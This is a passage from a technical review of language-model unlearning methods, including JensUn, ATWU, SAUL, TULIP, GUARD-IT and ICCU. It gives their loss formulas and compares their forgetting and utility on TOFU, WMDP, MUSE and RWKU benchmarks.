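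Benchmarks such as TOFU and MUSE test whether a method can remove what a model learned in fine-tuning, which is probably easier than removing what it learned in pretraining. A developer therefore has good reason to reject a method that ruins a model on these benchmarks. A good result, such as SimNPO's perfect utility score, is much weaker evidence that the method could remove a pretrained fact with as little damage. To compare the damage directly, experimenters would have to unlearn matched fine-tuned and pretrained facts to the same level, tune each method for both, and test what else the models had lost.

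## Which newer methods reduce the two failures?

Most methods proposed in 2025 and 2026 keep the usual two-part loss and change how the forget term works. Some add targets so that the model can't fall back on a rewording. Others limit how strongly or how long the term acts, or which layers it changes. A separate group leaves the weights unchanged and intercepts questions about the forgotten subject while the model is running.

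### Penalizing likely rewordings

Because of the squeezing effect, lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of its most likely alternatives, which often state the same fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* adds those alternatives to the forget loss. Its method is called *bootstrapping* because the extra targets come from the model's own predictions.

The token version takes the $k$ tokens that the model currently finds likeliest at each position and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, which gives a distribution $q$. It then mixes $q$ with the token $y$ from the stored answer:

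$$t=(1-m)\,e_y+m\,q,\qquad L=\sum_v t_v\log p_v.$$

Here $e_y$ puts all its weight on $y$, and $m$ sets how much of the push goes to the alternatives. With $m=0$ this is gradient ascent. If each token has its own logit, a step changes the logit of a likely alternative $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,p_v\left(1-\frac{m}{P}\right),$$

where $P$ is the combined probability of the $k$ tokens before rescaling. Under gradient ascent the change is $\eta p_v$. With $m=0.5$ and $P=0.95$, the alternatives still rise, at slightly less than half the speed, and they fall only if $m$ is larger than $P$. In this simple case the token version slows the squeezing and doesn't reverse it.

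The sequence version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. If the model is likely to generate the sentence "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical novels," that sentence becomes a target too. In the experiments, both versions steadily lowered the probability of likely rewordings, so the parameters that the answers share probably contribute to the drop.

The sequence version's gain over NPO depends on the test. When Llama-3.1-8B had to forget 20 TOFU authors, the combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.64 for the sequence version, 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained reference model. With ten authors, the sequence version scored 0.60 and NPO 0.53. On WMDP, both methods brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions close to guessing, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with the sequence version and to 44% with NPO. RMU kept MMLU accuracy at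 55% but removed slightly less biosecurity knowledge.

The forgetting score includes the probability of a paraphrased answer, and an LLM judge rated the new models' answers as less similar in meaning to the originals than the other methods' answers. Both checks test for reworded answers, which bootstrapping is meant to prevent, but the main comparisons don't include reworded questions.

### A bounded loss

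JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output $p$ and the desired output $q$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

This is always between zero and $\log 2$, about 0.69. The retain term uses the same divergence to keep the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original ones.

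The loss in ordinary refusal training also has a minimum, so the more important difference from JensUn is at the start of training. Let $a$ be the probability of the desired refusal token. The total size of the gradient on the logits is $2(1-a)$ for ordinary training and $a(1-a)\log\frac{1+a}{a}$ for JensUn. When the refusal token is very unlikely, at $a=0.001$, these are 2.0 and 0.007. JensUn's gradient is largest at intermediate values of $a$ and shrinks toward zero as $a$ approaches 0 or 1. Ordinary training makes its largest changes at the beginning, when the model still matches the original and a retain term of this kind has no gradient to oppose them.

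The main test asked Llama-3.2-3B the open questions about little-known historical events and scored the worst case across 15 paraphrases. A win rate of 50% means that the replies are as good as the original model's.

| Method | Forget set, worst case | Retain set, average | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 50% |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 48% |
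| KL divergence instead | 1.0% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 36% |
| NPO | 6.0% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 27% |
| GradDiff | 2.0% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 22% |
| RMU | 12.0% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 37% |

The KL row is the most informative comparison because the divergence differs while forgetting is almost the same. The model trained with JensUn kept more of the retain set and wrote much better replies.

All the methods trained on five paraphrases of each question, and the test used different ones. The 0% result shows that JensUn can forget thoroughly when the forget set has varied wordings, but it is little evidence of how JensUn would perform with one wording per fact.

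JensUn did more damage on RWKU, where the forget set consists of texts about ten famous people. Worst-case accuracy on questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on related questions that the model should still answer also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. General conversation was unharmed, with the win rate staying at 52%. The experiments cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters and single questions, not multi-turn conversations.

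### Weighting the words that carry the fact

Zhou and colleagues found that applying NPO only to the important words still removed most of a model's utility. *Learning What to Forget* suggests why. Its experiments combined word selection with a loss whose effect on a word weakens as the word becomes unlikely, and tested each part separately on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The score below is the percentage reduction in forget-set answers, measured on the worst-case paraphrase, minus the percentage lost on retained questions.

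| Words in the forget loss | Plain gradient ascent | Fading loss |
|---|---|---|
| All words | – | 41.5 |
| Only those marked as carrying the fact | 39.5 | 86.2 |

Plain gradient ascent did poorly even when given the exact words to suppress, and the fading loss did slightly better without them. Using the fading loss with the exact words more than doubled the score.

Marking the words takes outside help, which may also mean showing private data to another system. The paper's method, ATWU, learns the weights during unlearning. A small scorer reads the model's activation $h$ for each token and gives it a weight $g=\sigma(w\cdot h)$ between 0 and 1, where $w$ is the only thing the scorer has to learn. The token's forget loss is then

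$$g\,p^{\beta g}\log p.$$

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer. The retain loss keeps restoring the model's ability to predict phrases such as "writes in the genre of", which also appear in other authors' answers, so the forget loss on those phrases stays near zero. "Historical Fiction" in Carmen's answer gets no such correction, so its forget loss falls further, and the scorer can lower the total loss by moving weight to those words. An extra penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen level, since the scorer could otherwise select every word.

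The learned weights scored 78.1 in the same test, not far below the 86.2 for marked words. But they are less accurate than this suggests, because given one word that carries the fact and one that doesn't, they rank the pair correctly only about 75% of the time. Simple rules such as picking out nouns get 67% or 68%.

In the main comparison, the models had to forget 20 authors from TOFU or 10 famous people from RWKU. "Forgotten" is the percentage drop in worst-case forget-set answers, and "lost" is the percentage drop on retained questions.

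| Method | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: lost | TOFU: win rate | RWKU: forgotten | RWKU: lost | RWKU: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 46.0 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 11.0 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 50.5 | – | – | – |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 45.5 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 33.5 |

ATWU has the best balance on both benchmarks, though it still lost more than a fifth of the related knowledge on RWKU. Each figure comes from a single run.

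The table is also a test of JensUn by a different team (which thanks one of JensUn's developers for discussions). It confirms that JensUn forgets thoroughly even when questions are reworded, but not that it leaves ordinary replies intact. On TOFU, the win rate fell to 11% and the text became very repetitive. The search for settings may be partly responsible, because it favored runs that could no longer complete the stored forget-set answers but could still complete the retained ones. Such a search can't detect bad replies to other prompts.

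### Stopping when the model has forgotten enough

Choosing when to stop is a weak point of gradient ascent, and SAUL builds the stopping point into the training. Choi and colleagues minimize the loss on the retain set under the condition that the loss on the forget set reaches a chosen threshold $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta L_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_f(\theta)\geq\alpha.$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ controls how hard the training pushes on the forget set. Each step updates it by

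$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu(\alpha-L_f)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. While the forget loss is below the threshold, $\lambda$ grows. Once the loss is above it, $\lambda$ shrinks, and at zero the forget update switches off completely.

In this example, Carmen is the only author the model should forget, $\alpha=3$, $\mu=0.5$, and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The loss is averaged per token, so a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 5%. The invented figures below show $\lambda$ at successive updates.

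| Update | Forget loss | $\alpha-L_f$ | New $\lambda$ | What the training does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | Pushes the answer down |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | Pushes harder |
| 3 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 1.9 | Still pushes, though the loss has passed 3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0.9 | Pushes less |
| 5 | 5.4 | −2.4 | 0 | Trains on the retain set only |

If training on the retain set later brought Carmen's loss down to 2.8, $\lambda$ would rise to 0.1 and SAUL would start gently pushing the loss up again. Gradient ascent would have kept pushing at full strength throughout. SAUL also overshoots here, because the push continues until $\lambda$ falls to zero.

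SAUL uses sharpness-aware training, which computes each loss at slightly altered weights. It chooses the small change that would most help the model recover the forgotten answers or most harm the retained ones. Training this way should make the result survive small changes to the model. SAUL also keeps separate running averages of past gradients for forgetting and retaining, so that neither distorts the other's steps.

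Choi and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. Utility here is a combined judge score for retained authors, real authors and world facts after the model unlearned two authors.

| Version | Utility, original wording | Utility, reworded | Forget-set answers, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.9 | 69.5 | 50.0% |
| Full SAUL | 72.8 | 62.9 | 1.5% |
| Without sharpness-aware training | 66.0 | 61.7 | 1.0% |
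| Without the switch | 57.3 | 51.4 | 1.0% |
| Without either | 61.2 | 49.1 | 0.5% |

The switch improves utility the most, and it also helped when Choi and colleagues added it to three other methods. Sharpness-aware training helps on the original questions, but its gain on reworded ones is smaller than the variation between runs. Neither part explains why SAUL forgets well under rewording, since the version with neither forgot just as well. SAUL's advantage is that it does less damage to utility at that level of forgetting.

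The damage is still considerable, and some of it may come from over-unlearning, since Choi and colleagues tuned for almost no overlap with the stored answers. A less strict target might preserve more general performance, but they didn't compare one. After unlearning on WMDP, SAUL scored 54.2% on MMLU and the older BLUR scored 54.0%, with almost the same forgetting.

### Acting where the answer becomes readable

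RMU changes activations at one layer for every text. An experiment in *TULIP* suggests that the right layer differs from token to token. It used a Llama-3.1-8B model that knew ten TOFU authors and a retrained reference model that didn't. On text about those authors, the reference model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, since many are ordinary words. *TULIP* then replaced the reference model's activation at one layer, just before it predicted the next token, with the activation from the model that knew the facts. When this was done at a suitable layer, the reference model predicted every token correctly.

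The reference model had never learned the facts, so the layers after the transplant could only have turned the activation into a word. These layers do the same for every subject, which is a reason not to change them during unlearning. The layer from which the transplant worked varied widely between tokens.

A developer usually has no reference model, so TULIP estimates this layer by applying the model's own output matrix to its inner activations. For each token of a forget-set answer, it finds the earliest layer from which the correct token ranks first at every later layer. If $h$ is the normalized activation there and $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for the correct token, the forget loss is

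$$L_f=\left(\frac{h\cdot w_t}{\|h\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2.$$

The loss is zero when $h$ is perpendicular to $w_t$, meaning the activation no longer points toward "Historical". The loss can't exceed 1, and for that token it changes only the layers up to the chosen one. A retain term keeps the activations on the retain set from changing at all layers.

The robustness test used *forget quality*, the p-value of a statistical test that compares an unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the reference model. A value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the two models. The values here are averages over three runs, with ten authors to forget. The LUNAR method moves activations toward those that produce refusals.

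| Method | Original questions | Reworded | Rounded to 8 bits | Rounded to 4 bits | Utility, original | Utility, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

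Rewording hardly affected TULIP but brought NPO close to the 0.05 limit. SimNPO was already below that limit on the original questions. Rounding the weights to 4 bits hurt TULIP most, probably because TULIP changes the weights so little that the rounding erases some of the changes. Its average then fell below those of RMU and LUNAR, though all three stayed above 0.05. P-values don't measure how well a method unlearns, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.92 means little. The test used only one rewording per question, and trying many and taking the worst result could reveal more leakage.

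A smaller experiment supports sparing the later layers. When other methods applied their own losses at the layers that TULIP selects, utility rose from 0.80 to 0.94 for GradDiff, from 0.86 to 0.95 for NPO and from 0.88 to 0.94 for SimNPO. These were single runs, but the gains were large for all three methods, so updates to later layers probably cause part of the usual damage.

### Separating forgotten from retained knowledge

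Related knowledge suffers most because the model represents it in a similar way. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to separate the two before or during unlearning. For each forget-set question they take the model's average activation $f$, the activation $f^+$ for a paraphrase, and the activation $r$ for a retain-set example. They add this loss to an existing method:

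$$L_{\text{CL}}=-2\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{s(f,f^+)-s(f,r)}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

The function $s$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Training makes the representations of a question's two wordings more similar to each other and less similar to those of retained material.

To test whether the separation itself helps, Tang and Khanna first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with only this loss and the retain loss, and then ran ordinary SimNPO. The combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.77, compared with 0.73 for SimNPO alone over the same total number of passes through the data. With NPO in place of SimNPO, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.70. Separating the knowledge beforehand made it easier to remove, which fits the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues with parameters reserved for biology.

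Adding the loss during unlearning raised the combined score in every comparison, but sometimes had drawbacks. On MUSE's news articles, SimNPO's forgetting score rose from 0.45 to 0.88, while its score on retained knowledge fell from 0.48 to 0.42. A privacy measure, which is zero for the reference model, went from −91 to +89, a change from clear under-unlearning to clear over-unlearning. Training also took 34% to 49% longer on TOFU. The training uses paraphrases, but the main tests don't include reworded questions, so it is unclear whether the loss reduces failures on them.

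### Catching the question at run time

All the methods so far risk damage because they change weights that the model uses for other subjects. GUARD-IT, presented in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), does not change the weights. It first groups the forget-set texts by topic and stores the model's average activation for each group at an early layer. A small separate model turns each incoming question into a vector and compares it with the center of each group. If no group is similar enough to the question, the language model runs exactly as before.

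If a group matches, GUARD-IT takes the stored activation, removes the part that also occurs with retained texts, and rescales the rest. It subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of this vector $v$ from the current activation $h$ and restores the original length:

$$h'=(h-\alpha v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h-\alpha v\|}.$$

The activation therefore changes direction but not size, which helps the later layers go on producing normal sentences.

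*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) uses written rules. A language model reads sample texts from each topic in the forget set and writes a one-sentence description of what to refuse. The developer can then delete the forget set. When a question arrives, the system first compares vectors, much as GUARD-IT does, to check whether the question is close to a forgotten topic. If it is, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether they apply. This second check helps because a harmless question can resemble a forbidden one. Adding it reduced the share of MMLU questions the system refused from 5.0% to 3.1%.

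Both approaches can handle rewording because the models that produce the vectors learned to place texts with the same meaning close together. They don't depend on the wording of one stored answer. After all the TOFU requests, Pan and Wang measured how often their system refused questions about the 20 forgotten authors and the 180 retained ones:

| Questions | Forgotten authors refused | Retained authors refused |
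|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5% | 0.6% |
| Paraphrased | 94.0% | 1.4% |
| Translated into French | 93.8% | 1.8% |
| Translated into Russian | 94.5% | 4.9% |

A simpler classifier scored 92.0% on paraphrases but only 11.3% in Russian. *ICCU* uses vectors from a multilingual model, which probably explains the difference.

General performance suffers little because a question that doesn't trigger the gate gets the original model's answer. The main harm comes from false alarms, when an unrelated question triggers the gate. On WMDP, *ICCU* lowered Qwen3-14B's biosecurity accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1%, while MMLU fell only from 74.7% to 73.1%. GUARD-IT kept TOFU utility within 0.01 of the original in all six combinations of Llama model and forget set. It also handled ten deletion requests in a row, after which half of the weight-changing runs had a combined score of zero.

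The gates still miss some questions. GUARD-IT's gate fired on 86% of forget-set questions, and on 74% when Turani and colleagues put the questions inside known jailbreak templates. They report that paraphrasing a question doesn't affect the gate. Neither paper's main tests include prompts that ask about a forgotten person and a retained person together. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO, an earlier gated method, failed on such prompts.

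A more basic objection is that the knowledge is still in the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the gate and immediately recover all of it. Turani and colleagues accept this and recommend their method only for models that a company runs on its own servers. They add that the stored activations, which come from the forget set, also need protection. The objection is most serious for hazardous knowledge, since Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a safer alternative to refusals.

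Pan and Wang reply that methods that change the weights also often leave the knowledge recoverable. The evidence on relearning and on answers in the inner layers supports them, but recovering knowledge from models with changed weights at least takes further training or special tools. Leaving the weights unchanged also lets a developer cancel a mistaken request by deleting its rule.

GUARD-IT changes the model's probabilities as well as making it refuse. Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. This lowered forget quality from 0.77 to 0.003 on a 1-billion-parameter model with two authors to forget. The model's answers still overlapped heavily with the stored ones, so it apparently often failed to follow the instruction. A larger model might refuse more reliably, but refusing would still not make it behave like a model that had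 never seen the facts.

### Do different teams get the same results?

Most of the evidence for these methods, except JensUn, comes from their developers. They compare each method mainly with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, on models of at most 14 billion parameters and often on TOFU. Other teams have used the same older methods, so their results can help check whether a new method was compared with strong baselines.

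RMU's results vary widely between papers. In the TULIP experiments, Zephyr-7B still scored 45.2% on biosecurity after RMU, with MMLU at 51.2%. TULIP did better on both, with 37.0% and 52.8%. But in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, RMU lowered the same model's biosecurity score to 29% and kept MMLU at 55%, beating TULIP's results on both. RMU also came close to the best methods on TOFU after careful tuning in *Learning What to Forget*. It did far worse in *ICCU*, where Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy fell from 60.6% to 26.4%. The model there had to unlearn three subjects one after another, which is harder, whereas Fan and colleagues had measured 60% after a single request.

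Rankings of the older methods also differ between papers. On TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* ranks NPO first and SimNPO last among the existing methods when the model has to forget 20 authors, while Tang and Khanna rank SimNPO first on the same benchmark and model. The two papers use different scores and settings. A lead of a few points over SimNPO or RMU in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better. Comparisons that change only one part of a method, such as removing SAUL's switch or replacing JensUn's divergence, depend much less on how well researchers tuned the competing methods.
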